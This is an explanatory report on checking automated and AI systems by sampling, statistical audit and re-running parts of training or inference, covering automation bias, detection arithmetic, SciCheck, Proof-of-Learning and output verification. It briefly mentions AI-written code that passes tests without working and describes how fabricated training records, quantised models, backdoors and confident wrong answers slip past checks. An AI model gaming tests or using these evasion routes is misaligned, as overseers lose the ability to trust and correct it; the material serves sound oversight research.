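# Overseeing automated systems without redoing their work: partial reconstruction, statistical challenge and cross-checking

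## Why nobody can redo all the work, and what a partial check can show

Overseeing an automated system means checking the work people have delegated to it and acting when that work is wrong. Welfare offices, hospitals, banks and software companies all delegate work to such systems, which range from fixed sets of programmed rules to large AI models. The overseer is the person or body responsible for the checking, and may be a single official, an audit office or a court. An overseer needs to keep the ability to take back control, which means being able to find out that delegated work is wrong and then stop, correct or replace it. An auditor who finds thousands of wrong decisions but cannot get any of them reversed lacks this ability, as does a manager who can stop the system but has no way of knowing when to do so.

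The most thorough check is a full redo, in which someone independently repeats all of the system's work and compares the results. At a hypothetical agency, an automated system decides 100,000 benefit claims a year. An officer needs 30 minutes to review one claim in full by reading the application, looking up the income records, applying the rules and reaching a decision. A full redo would therefore take 50,000 hours, roughly a year's work for thirty full-time officers. An agency that could spare that many officers would probably not have needed the system. The agency has only 1,000 hours for checking, so it can either review 2,000 claims (2%) in full or spend 36 seconds on each of the 100,000.

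Several methods are meant to get more out of those hours. In a partial reconstruction, the overseer repeats or rebuilds selected parts of the work and compares the results with what the system claims. A statistical audit uses a sample to estimate the failure rate, the share of items that are wrong. People outside the agency can bring a statistical challenge, an objection based on a pattern across many decisions, such as a much higher refusal rate for one group of claimants. A cross-check is a second judgement of the same work, made by another person or system without relying on the first. It becomes less useful as error correlation rises, that is, as the two checkers fail on the same items more often. Large organisations tend to end up with a mixed arrangement, a standing combination of people, machines and institutions that divide the checking and the power to act among them.

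### Before the decision and after it

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) use "control" only for operational measures that aim to prevent failures before or during a system's operation. They use "oversight" for work done after the fact or at the level of policy and governance, which includes detecting failures, remedying them and creating incentives to improve. A rule in the agency's software that blocks any payment above the legal maximum is control, and a monthly review of last month's refusals is oversight. They add that oversight meant to prevent failures always needs some control. For example, an alarm triggered by an unusual run of refusals prevents nothing unless someone can then hold the letters back.

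Whether a check counts as oversight or control depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human inspector at the end. The inspector can be seen as overseeing the line from outside, or as a control built into a single system that includes the line. For the person whose claim is at stake, the useful distinction is whether the check can still change the outcome. An officer who examines a refusal before the letter goes out is a first-degree overseer and can change it, while one who examines it a month later is a second-degree overseer and can only correct it after it has affected the claimant.

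Regulators do not always use the words as Manheim and Homewood do. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is the authority that supervises how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) concentrates on people who watch a system in operation and can intervene before its output takes effect, which would count as control on the narrower definition. Practice is mixed as well. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who work with software agents, AI systems that plan and carry out programming tasks by themselves. The developers set limits before the agent began, planned the task together with it, watched it run and reviewed the code afterwards. (Twelve of the 17 worked for the same company as the interviewers, so the study is a description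 of early habits more than a survey.)

Timing also affects how the agency can use its hours. Checking before the decision can catch errors before they take effect, but to protect every claimant the agency has to check every claim, at 36 seconds each. If it reviews claims afterwards, it can choose which ones to check and give each the full 30 minutes, but errors will stay in force for a while.

### More work than reviewers can read

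In software development, where AI systems now produce much of the output, the volume of work can grow faster than the number of people checking it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked for output to double within twelve months with the help of AI. The study measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues can review before they go in. The average number per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

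The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human reviews also became less likely to include a written comment. The share of pull requests on which a person commented fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed near 50%. The amount of substantive attention reviewers gave seemed to stay constant. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number he or she approved without comment roughly doubled.

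AI's contribution to the growth is less certain than the growth itself, because developers chose when and how heavily to use the tools. The more cautious estimate from He et al. attributes a factor of 1.46 to AI use. They also found no obvious fall in quality, since the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. This is somewhat reassuring, but developers reverse a change only after somebody notices a fault, and the count of reversals also misses incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. He et al. treat the result only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

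The companies that build the most advanced AI systems are further along. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, collect statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. The companies reported these figures themselves, and people may still have read the AI-written code carefully. To estimate how closely people review code, Bodkin and colleagues examined public code from 224 organisations. By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand changed lines had fallen to 36% of the early-2024 rate on changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% on the rest. Comments per line are an indirect sign of attention, since a long, repetitive change may need few remarks and a careful reviewer may leave none. But the decline is consistent with the company study. Bodkin and colleagues conclude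 that the quantity of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand.

### What happens when people only approve

Faced with such quantities, many organisations ask a person to approve what the system proposes. In the benefits agency, this is the 36-second option. Lawmakers have relied heavily on this approach. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made by a machine alone, fourteen stress that an official keeps discretion, and seven require the human contribution to be "meaningful". Green compared these expectations with research on how people work with algorithms and concluded that people cannot reliably do what the policies require.

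The best-known obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system and to examine a case less closely because the system has already dealt with it. It causes omission errors, in which a person does nothing because the system raised no alert, as when an officer overlooks a missing supplement that the software did not flag. It also causes commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice despite contrary evidence, as when an officer confirms a refusal even though the file contains valid proof of income. Training reduces the bias somewhat, but studies Green cites found that it persisted even after training and explicit instructions to verify. Explanations do not reliably help either, and in some experiments they made people trust wrong recommendations more.

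People often defer to algorithms too readily, and when they do overrule them, they often do it badly. Police officers in London who used live facial recognition judged the computer's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges frequently departed from the advice of risk-assessment tools, but mostly to detain people whom the tools had recommended for release. Green does report one evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, in the United States, in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors. On balance, though, the research is unfavourable to human oversight, and it led Green to propose that agencies justify an algorithm publicly before they adopt it, instead of relying on the official who makes the final decision.

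Much of Green's evidence concerns statistical predictions and predates today's AI models. The EDPS paper cites later studies with similar results. In a 2023 experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their level of experience. In a more recent study of 1,400 recruitment and lending professionals by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, some received recommendations from a system designed to limit bias and others from one that was not. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness.

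The EDPS presents its evidence as twelve mistaken assumptions in three groups. Two concern the technology: that a system will meet only the conditions its designers foresaw, and that it will hand over to a person when it meets something unusual. Seven concern how people and systems work together, including the beliefs that automation leaves human judgement unaffected, that operators have the authority and practical means to overrule the system, and that a human check can make up for a defective product. The last three are that operators know what to do, are able to do it, and have intentions that fit the role.

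Two of the EDPS's cases closely resemble the imaginary agency. Between 2014 and 2019, the Polish employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to step in, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. In Australia, the Robodebt scheme compared tax records with the incomes that welfare recipients had declared and issued debt notices where they differed. Staff formally had to validate the notices, but their performance targets rewarded the number issued, and many staff passed them on without proper review. Automation bias alone would not account for either case, because the staff had reasons to let the output through that better training alone would not have removed.

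This evidence does not count against an officer who takes 30 minutes to decide the claim afresh. Green mentions experiments in which people did better when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. So the agency will probably get more from the 1,000 hours by reviewing fewer claims at greater length, and by not telling the reviewing officer at the outset what the system decided.

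### When checking costs less than doing

Redoing the work takes thirty minutes, but some checks are much quicker. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 takes trial and error, while confirming that 89 and 97 have that product takes one multiplication. Some administrative decisions are almost as easy to check. If the system records that it refused a claim because the applicant's income in June exceeded the limit, an officer can compare one payslip with one rule in a few minutes.

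In a few minutes, the officer can check a reason the system gives, but cannot establish that the system overlooked nothing. A dependent child or an exemption for disability might have changed the result, and to rule that out someone has to read the whole file, which takes 30 minutes.

Checking a prediction can take as much work as making one. When an algorithm rates the risk that a defendant will reoffend, nothing in the file proves the rating right or wrong on the day of the hearing. Green argues that judging such a prediction is harder than making one's own. The overseer has to form a view of the case and, if it differs from the algorithm's, decide which to trust, even though the agency adopted the algorithm because it believed the algorithm predicted better than its staff.

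Computer code lies somewhere in between. The developers who spoke to Dhanorkar and colleagues found agent-written code difficult to review. Some relied instead on tests, small programs that run the code and compare its result with the expected one, and treated a pass as a guarantee that the code was correct. Tests take little effort and catch many errors, but they cover only behaviour that somebody thought to test, and researchers have documented AI-written repairs that pass every test and still do not work.

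### How many checks it takes to find an error

Suppose that the agency settles for full reviews of a few claims. The chance that these reviews reveal a problem follows from a short calculation. Let p be the failure rate, the share of the system's decisions that are wrong. A random claim is then correct with probability 1 - p. Two independent random claims are both correct with probability (1 - p) × (1 - p), and n of them are all correct with probability (1 - p)^n. In every other case the reviewers come across at least one wrong decision, so the detection probability, the chance of finding at least one failure when failures exist, is

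1 - (1 - p)^n.

To reach a detection probability D, the agency needs n = ln(1 - D) / ln(1 - p) checks, rounded up. If the failure rate p is 25%, 16 checks fall just short of a 99% detection probability and 17 exceed it. Bodkin and colleagues use the same arithmetic to set a budget for audits in which developers must explain AI-written work to an examiner. Their counts for failure rates of 25% and 10% appear below, along with the count for 1% and the cost to the benefits agency.

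| Failure rate | Wrong claims a year | Checks for 50% detection | Checks for 90% detection | Checks for 99% detection | Hours for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25,000 | 3 | 9 | 17 | 8.5 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 7 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 69 | 230 | 459 | 229.5 |

The formula does not include the total number of claims. If the agency's caseload grew from 100,000 to ten million and the failure rate stayed at 1%, 459 random checks would still find an error with 99% probability. Partial checks therefore remain worthwhile when the caseload grows faster than the number of reviewers. At low failure rates, the number of checks needed for 99% detection is about 4.6 divided by the failure rate p, so a rate ten times lower requires about ten times as many checks. At a failure rate of 0.1%, which still means 100 wrong decisions a year in a caseload of 100,000, the agency would need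 4,603 checks. Its 2,000 reviews would find an error with a probability of about 86%. If only one of the 100,000 decisions is disastrous, a random sample of 2,000 has a 2% chance of including it. For rare failures, Bodkin and colleagues recommend that auditors also use signs of risk to choose what to examine.

Detecting a problem also leaves most of the errors in place. At a failure rate of 1%, the agency's 2,000 reviews will find about 20 of the 1,000 wrong decisions. The other 980 stay in force until someone works out from those 20 what went wrong and looks for similar cases.

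The calculation rests on assumptions that an agency can easily break. A spot-check must select claims at random, in a way that neither the system nor the people who run it can predict. If staff know that reviewers always take the first files of the month, those files will be in good order even if the rest are not. Staff could also tidy up a file once they learn that reviewers want it. The agency can guard against this with a commitment, which is a record of every decision, fixed before anyone chooses the checks so that nobody can alter it afterwards. The draws must also be independent. Fifty claims from one office on one afternoon may all share the same fault, or all lack it, in which case the reviewer learns little more from them than from one claim.

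The formula also assumes that reviewers recognise every wrong decision they check. If they miss half of the errors through automation bias or haste, a failure rate of 1% looks like 0.5%, and the agency needs 919 checks instead of the planned 459. If reviewers share the system's mistake, for example because both rely on the same misreading of a regulation, no number of checks will reveal it. Reviewers can also make false rejections, where they judge correct work to be wrong. If this happens with 1% of correct claims, the 2,000 reviews produce about 20 false alarms alongside the 20 real errors, and the agency has to look at each flagged claim again before it acts.

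### Access, blind spots and the power to act

An agency comparing methods of checking therefore needs to know, besides the price per check, what access each method requires, which errors it misses, and who can act on the result. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026), a perspective article without new data, raises similar questions. It argues that the safety of an AI system in use depends on whether its errors remain visible, contestable, containable and recoverable, and it warns of human review that exists on paper while the reviewers lack time, evidence or authority.

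Different methods need different access. An officer who redoes a claim needs the whole file, including documents that the system may never have read. Someone rerunning part of the computation needs the software and its exact inputs, while a group of refused claimants may have only the outcomes. Each of them will miss something. The officer can spot a wrong refusal but cannot tell from one claim that the system refuses people from one district twice as often as people from other districts. The claimants may see that pattern but be unable to tell which refusals were wrong.

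Authority is the easiest of the three to take for granted. The Polish advisers had the file, knew the job seeker and had a formal right to change the category, but in some offices their managers would not let them use it. An agency can establish part of this authority in advance with a gate, a rule that work may not proceed until a stated check has been passed. The benefits agency might decide to send no refusal letters until officers have reviewed a random sample of that week's refusals, and name the person who can hold the letters back.

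## Re-running selected parts of a computation

When the delegated work is a computation, an overseer can repeat part of it on another machine and compare the results. For the benefits agency, this is simple if its system is an ordinary program with fixed rules. An auditor loads the same version of the program, enters the recorded data for one claim and should get exactly the recorded decision. If the decision differs, something in the agency's record is wrong.

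The comparison is harder for AI models, because two runs of the same computation often give slightly different results even when both are done honestly. The overseer has to tolerate small differences, so false work can pass if its results are close enough to the correct ones. Researchers have studied this problem for training neural networks and for the outputs of models already in use.

### Checking a training run in segments

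A neural network's behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights, which training adjusts in many small steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, and shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Someone who receives the finished network cannot tell from the weights alone which data the developer used or whether the training happened as described.

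Repeating the whole training would take as much computation as the original and still not verify the result. Training usually starts from random weights, and runs with different starting points arrive at different weights that are equally valid. But a few dozen steps from a saved state are repeatable, apart from tiny numerical differences. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, used this repeatability to build a checking procedure for scientists who want to rely on each other's trained networks.

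The developer first posts a plan that fixes the data, the structure of the network and the training settings. During training, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals. Each checkpoint holds the weights and anything else needed to resume training from that point, such as the internal state of the training algorithm. Saving a checkpoint every 50 steps divides a 10,000-step run into 200 segments.

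The developer then uses a hash to commit to the checkpoints without publishing them. A hash is a short string that a standard formula computes from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and in practice nobody can construct a second file with the same hash. The developer can combine the hashes of many checkpoints into one string and later prove that a particular checkpoint was among them. In SciCheck's design, the developer posts one such string to a tamper-evident public ledger after each epoch, which is one pass through the training data.

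Only after the commitment does the verifier draw segments at random. The random numbers must come from a source that did not exist when the developer made the commitment, so that nobody could have prepared the right segments. For each segment drawn, the developer hands over the starting checkpoint, the list of batches and the claimed final weights. The verifier confirms that they match the commitment, repeats the 50 steps and computes

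error = (distance from the recomputed final weights to the claimed ones) / (distance from the recomputed final weights to the starting weights).

Suppose the 50 steps move the weights by a distance of 2, and the verifier's result lies 0.002 from the claimed one. The error is then 0.001, which numerical noise could explain. If the developer skipped the segment and submitted its starting weights as the final ones, the error is exactly 1. The verifier accepts the run if every segment drawn has an error below the tolerance. To set the tolerance, the verifier does an honest training run, re-runs segments of it, and multiplies the largest error by a safety margin, which is ten in SciCheck.

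Storing every checkpoint until the end of training takes a lot of space. Committing one epoch at a time lets the developer delete the segments that the verifier has not drawn, which reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17 in Nguyen and colleagues' measurements. However, the developer then sees some of the draws during training. If the number of draws is fixed in advance, the developer will know when the last one has been made and that the remaining training will go unchecked. Nguyen and colleagues suggest deciding separately for each segment whether to check it, so that past draws give no information about later ones.

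### From ownership disputes to international agreements

The idea of re-running segments goes back to Proof-of-Learning, a 2021 scheme for settling who owns a trained model. Shavit (2023) explains in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that the owner keeps a transcript of the training, with the settings, data order and a series of checkpoints, which someone who had only copied the model would not have. A verifier checks that the starting weights look random, picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, and retrains from one to the next. Researchers have since shown that forged training records could pass early schemes of this kind.

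Shavit wanted to use transcripts for a harder task, checking on a government's behalf whether a company or another state has followed agreed rules on training large models. In an ownership dispute, the forger is an outsider trying to avoid the cost of training, but a developer who has broken a rule knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend more on a false one than the original training cost.

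Under Shavit's proposal, the specialised chips that developers use for training would occasionally record a hash of the weights in their memory. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and for every hash they found, the developer would have to supply a training transcript that leads to those weights. The two sides would re-run segments of the transcript on a "trusted cluster", a set of computers that both trust and that has no outside connections, so that the inspectors never see the data or the model.

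Shavit also estimated that, with ten million chips in the world, inspectors would need to make about 232,000 chip inspections a year to have a 90% chance of finding a training run of about 10^25 arithmetic operations within 30 days of its end. If one inspector can handle 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021. The estimate assumes that the chips record their activity reliably and that inspectors can recognise a false transcript. Shavit presented the second assumption as an open problem.

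*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents a protocol meant to let a verifier reject checkpoints that the declared training could not have produced. It is also meant to prevent a developer from finding a second, harmless-looking dataset that would produce the same weights if trained on. To do this, the protocol derives the random starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset. Changing a single character of one example changes the order completely, so a developer cannot adjust the data afterwards to fit a result.

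Choi and colleagues added a test that takes little compute and requires no retraining. A network does unusually well on examples it has just seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. A verifier can therefore take a few examples from each segment and check whether the checkpoint after the segment does better on them than the checkpoint before it. Choi and colleagues tried this on the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, an early language model. With 1% of the training data, their new tests took about 1.3% as much compute as the original training, not counting any retraining of segments.

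Retraining can reveal data that the developer left out of the declaration, which the low-compute test cannot do because the verifier does not know which examples to try. In one experiment, Choi and colleagues added 5% undeclared computer code to a single segment. When they re-ran the segment on the declared data, the result was noticeably further from the reported weights than honest repetitions were. The weights had also moved unusually far in that segment, so a verifier would know where to look. A modest addition confined to a few segments would still go undetected.

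In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues include re-execution in one of the six largely independent layers of verification they describe, which range from security features in chips to whistleblower programmes. In this layer, states would attach sensors to data centres. Re-running random segments would test whether the declared training took place as described, but would not uncover undeclared training. Power meters and other sensors would therefore estimate how much computing a data centre had done, and inspectors would check whether the declared work accounted for nearly all of it. The paper proposes checking deployed models in the same way, by re-running a random sample of user requests.

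Their study is a working paper that had not gone through formal peer review, and the technology it describes is largely unbuilt or untested. They think states could eventually become confident in such a system, but expect the layers that depend on chips and sensors to remain possible to circumvent until research advances considerably.

### What SciCheck found and what it cost

SciCheck is a much smaller project, but Nguyen and colleagues could measure how well it worked. They trained three kinds of network with 100,000 to 500,000 weights each. One classified particle-physics data, one distinguished cats from dogs, and the third, an autoencoder, compressed and reconstructed handwritten digits. They had 2,700 training runs to check, 1,620 in the main experiment and 1,080 in two control experiments.

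In the dishonest runs, the developer reversed the sign of some adjustments to the weights, corrupted some of the training examples, or stopped training early and fabricated the rest of the record. Each kind of cheating affected 10%, 30% or 50% of the adjustments, examples or steps. Nguyen and colleagues report the results as F1 scores, which combine the share of rejected runs that were dishonest with the share of dishonest runs that the verifier rejected. A perfect verifier scores 1, and one who rejects every run would have scored 0.40 here.

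| Network | F1 | Honest runs rejected | Dishonest runs accepted | One retraining | Full verification | Re-running ten segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle physics | 0.966 | 0% | 4.4% | 24.8 s | 51.6 s | 0.38 s |
| Cats and dogs | 0.906 | 4.4% | 5.7% | 7.0 s | 12.0 s | 0.88 s |
| Handwritten digits | 0.976 | 0% | 3.7% | 6.2 s | 14.6 s | 0.34 s |

The accuracy figures cover all sizes in the main experiment, and the times are for networks with about 300,000 weights.

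SciCheck re-runs segments of the computation and adds a statistical check. At each step, the developer records summary figures about the gradient, which is the list of adjustments that the step suggests for the weights. The verifier trains a reference network under the same plan and compares the two sets of figures. One of these figures, the effective signal, is the square of the average adjustment divided by the average of the squared adjustments. If a developer cheats by reversing the sign of each adjustment with probability s, the squares stay the same while the average is multiplied by 1 - 2s. The effective signal therefore falls to (1 - 2s)^2 of its original value, which is 64% when s is 10% and 16% when s is 30%.

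The verifier rejected runs whose effective signal was below 40% of the reference. It caught every run with 30% or 50% of the signs reversed. With 10% reversed, it caught no runs for two of the networks and 29% of runs for the third.

To fabricate runs, the developer filled the missing part of the record with figures from genuine training plus a little random noise, so the figures looked like those of an honest run. Nguyen and colleagues tried three statistical detectors. Given one fabricated and one honest run, none gave the fabricated run the higher suspicion score more than 56% of the time, barely better than a coin toss, so no choice of threshold would make the scores a useful test.

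Re-executing a segment shows whether the computation leads from one checkpoint to the next, without relying on the reported figures. In a wholly fabricated segment the submitted weights had not changed, so the error was 1. The tolerance never exceeded 0.84, so drawing one such segment was enough to detect the fabrication. If 10% of a run is fabricated and the verifier draws ten segments, the detection formula for spot-checks predicts that up to 35% of such runs will pass, and in the experiments 31% to 49% did. When the developer had fabricated 30% of the run, 2% to 4% passed, and at 50% none did. To catch at least 95% of runs that are 10% fabricated, a verifier needs to draw 29 segments.

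Re-execution alone did as well as the two layers together on two of the networks and slightly better on the cats and dogs, where the statistical layer mainly added false rejections. The full procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as one retraining. Most of that time went to the verifier's reference run, a complete training run, while re-running the ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds in every case. A verifier cannot skip the reference run, because it also sets the tolerance. A shorter run might be enough for that and would make the method much faster, but this would need to be tested.

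The networks were also tiny by current standards, and Nguyen and colleagues did not build the ledger or test forgers who design their records to survive re-execution. The results show that re-execution can detect fabrication that statistics miss, but they do not yet show how well it would work against a determined developer of a large model.

### Repeating the outputs of a deployed model

Most organisations that use AI do not train their own models and see only the outputs. A company that pays a provider to run a certain model may want to know whether the provider is running a cheaper version instead. A common way to save money is quantisation, which stores the model's numbers with less precision. Faults can also occur by accident. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions an error in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks and caused the model to insert Thai or Chinese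 characters into answers to English questions.

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding a second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it first adds 0.4 and 0.4 to get 0.8, and then adds 100, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. The machines that run AI models keep more digits but perform vast numbers of additions, and the order can change with the type of chip, the software and the number of requests being handled.

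A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score for every possible next token, and a sampling program then chooses one at random, favouring high scores. A tiny difference in the scores between two runs occasionally changes the choice, and the texts may diverge from then on. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large model received the same input 1,000 times and produced 80 different outputs, even though the program always chose the token with the highest score.

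Their method removes the deliberate randomness and measures the remaining differences. The provider and the verifier share a seed, the number from which a computer generates its random numbers. In the most common sampling method, the program adds random noise to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The same seed produces the same noise, so the verifier can work out which token the program should have chosen at each position. If the provider's token differs, the verifier records the gap between the two tokens' totals. A gap of 0.01 may well come from rounding, but a gap of 3 is hard to explain that way.

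The verifier can check the text without generating it again by giving the model the prompt together with the provider's complete answer. The model then computes the scores for all positions in parallel, often three to five times as fast as generating the text. Later positions can still be compared after a harmless difference, because the verifier always continues from the token the provider chose.

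In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest providers and the verifier. The average gap over 300 tokens identified a model quantised to four bits with an AUC above 0.999, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is complete separation. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory of the conversation at lower precision, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. Comparing compressed records of the model's internal computations revealed four-bit quantisation after two tokens, but this method can only show that the right model processed the text, not that it wrote the text.

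The method was less sensitive when the verifier had to accept several kinds of hardware that an honest provider might use. For one model with 30 billion weights, the differences between two types of chip were large enough to hide a small change in the randomness of sampling, which the verifier could detect when both sides used the same hardware. One widely used software package, running the correct model, deviated about as much as a version with reduced precision. Karvonen and colleagues left the package out of their main comparison and noted that users have to decide whether such differences are acceptable. So the tolerance also depends on what the customer and the provider agree to count as the same computation.

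Deterministic execution would remove most of this difficulty. If the model, the software and the chip stay the same, special routines can carry out the additions in a way that always gives the same result. The verifier could then re-run an output once and check that it matches exactly, without any tolerance. Baker and colleagues list further sources of variation and a remedy for each:

- The provider records the seeds.
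- The verifier re-runs whole batches of requests, because in some models the requests in a batch affect one another.
- Both sides use whole-number arithmetic, in which the order of additions makes no difference.
- They also round in the same way.

They consider exact repetition feasible. Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical comparison to remain necessary because real services use a mix of chips and software. The two views are compatible because an international agreement could prescribe the equipment, while a customer comparing several providers usually cannot.

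### How much difference to tolerate

A verifier without a shared seed or access to the model's scores can compare only the finished texts. Alimoğlu (2026), in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification of Nondeterministic Compound AI*, studied this situation in a small pipeline that chained a call to a language model, a search for relevant passages and a tool that fetched a random number. Different organisations might run the stages of such a pipeline on their own machines, and any of them might report its output dishonestly.

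The language model phrased its answer differently each time, so Alimoğlu compared answers by meaning. A second model turned each text into a list of numbers, and the distance between two lists was near 0 for very similar texts and near 1 for unrelated ones. The check accepted a pair of answers if their distance was below a threshold, which he set at 0.608 using the answers to 15 questions. On 15 other questions, it accepted 44 of 45 pairs of honest answers to the same question and rejected 104 of 105 pairs of answers to different questions. The result looks good, but the true rate of false rejections is uncertain because the 45 pairs came from only 15 questions.

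The check looked good at first because the dishonest party had answered a different question, which is easy to recognise. Alimoğlu then had the dishonest party answer the right question confidently and wrongly. Of 29 fabricated answers, 26 passed with one re-run and 27 passed with five. One that passed reversed the order and the dates of two battles in the American Civil War, but it was still only 0.115 away from a correct answer because the measure reflects what a text is about, and both texts were about the same battles.

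More re-runs did not help detect fabricated answers because the typical distance between those answers and the re-runs was far below the threshold of 0.608. The median distance was 0.088 for honest answers, 0.240 for fabricated answers and 0.967 for answers to other questions. Re-running the same item only gives a more precise estimate of its distance, whereas each additional claim or training segment drawn is a new chance to find a bad one.

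Alimoğlu also tried a threshold that adapts to each case. The verifier re-runs the stage five times and accepts the claimed answer only if its median distance from the five results is no greater than their average distance from each other plus one standard deviation. The threshold is therefore very tight when a question nearly always produces the same answer. This rule detected 19 of the 29 fabrications and rejected none of the 15 honest answers. The best fixed threshold that also accepted every honest answer detected 9 fabrications, and Alimoğlu could identify it only because he already knew which answers were false.

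The number of re-runs does matter with the adaptive rule, because the rule uses them to estimate how much variation is normal. With three re-runs instead of five, it rejected 3 of the 15 honest answers. With five, it still accepted ten fabrications, including the one about the battles. These are small numbers from a single pipeline, but the same problem will probably arise wherever a verifier compares free text by general similarity.

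A loose tolerance can be a problem in training as well. For the cats-and-dogs network, Nguyen and colleagues' tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, because some of the chip's operations were not exactly repeatable. One fabricated run passed even though the verifier had drawn a segment in which training had stopped after 35 of the 50 steps. Its error was 0.58, below the tolerance of 0.65 for that case.

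A checker can allow less difference between the original output and the re-run when the record specifies more of the computation. If the checker has the seed, the exact model and matching equipment, the provider has little room to deviate undetected. If the record contains only a question and an answer, many false answers could pass the check. An organisation that wants to check outputs later should therefore decide what to record before the system goes into use.

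### Missing records, rare faults and faithful errors

Re-running a computation requires its records. In Alimoğlu's scheme, the verifier needs the input, the output, the surrounding conditions and the rule for comparing results. If any of these is missing, the verdict is "unavailable". The verifier cannot tell whether the other party withheld the record or the network failed. Alimoğlu gives this verdict the same consequence as a failed comparison, because otherwise a dishonest party could avoid that consequence by withholding evidence. The environment can also change, for example when a provider alters a model but keeps its name, and even an honest answer may then no longer be reproducible.

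The records must also be complete. A party that dislikes a result may never commit it to the record, in which case there is nothing to draw. To detect such gaps, the overseer needs an independent count. Baker and colleagues would use power meters for this, and the benefits agency could compare the number of recorded decisions with the number of letters it has posted. For training, the verifier must also confirm that the segments join up and that the last one ends at the model the developer actually submitted. (The same saved states would let an overseer return a model to an earlier point and question it.)

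Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the data from a deployed model adds about 0.01% or less to the cost of running it. But the data may include medical files or state secrets, so they suggest storing it only briefly, or letting the verifier choose a random sample of the hashes so that the provider keeps only the matching data. Re-running training segments also requires suitable hardware, which the verifier may not be able to obtain. Choi and colleagues' method of fixing the training data in advance does not work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of that data during training.

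Random checks are unlikely to find rare faults. Ten segments covered between 1.5% and 12% of a SciCheck run, so checking ten at random had the same 1.5% to 12% chance of finding a single bad segment. One bad segment might be enough for someone to plant a hidden fault. Choi and colleagues likewise accept that their methods would miss small additions to the training data, including those that could insert a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

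Even a perfect match shows only that the declared procedure produced the declared result. SciCheck can confirm that a developer followed the plan, but not that the plan was sensible or how the developer arrived at it. Baker and colleagues note similarly that a state may comply with a treaty's limit on training or required test score, but that a separate analysis is needed to establish whether the rule reduces the danger that led to the agreement. If the benefits agency's program misapplies the disability exemption, an auditor who re-runs a wrongly refused claim will get the same refusal.

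## Checking a long argument with few human judgements

Re-running works for steps that a machine can repeat, but other steps depend on human judgement. Suppose the benefits agency's system refuses a claim because the claimant earned more than the yearly limit of 20,000 euros. The claimant does short delivery jobs, and the bank file shows 1,024 incoming payments. The system had to classify each one as income or something else, such as a friend's share of a restaurant bill. An officer who reviews all 1,024 classifications is redoing the work in full. Computer scientists have looked for ways to test such a result with far fewer judgements.

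### Interactive proofs

Most of these methods build on the interactive proof, introduced in 1985. A powerful but untrusted prover makes a claim, and a much weaker verifier asks questions before accepting or rejecting it. Suppose a colour-blind man holds two balls that look identical to him, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. He puts the balls behind his back, swaps them or leaves them as they are, then shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. The friend can always tell if the colours differ, but if they are the same she can only guess, and will be right half the time. The chance that she guesses correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

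This test has the two properties that define an interactive proof. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim. Soundness means that no prover can convince the verifier of a false claim, except with small probability.

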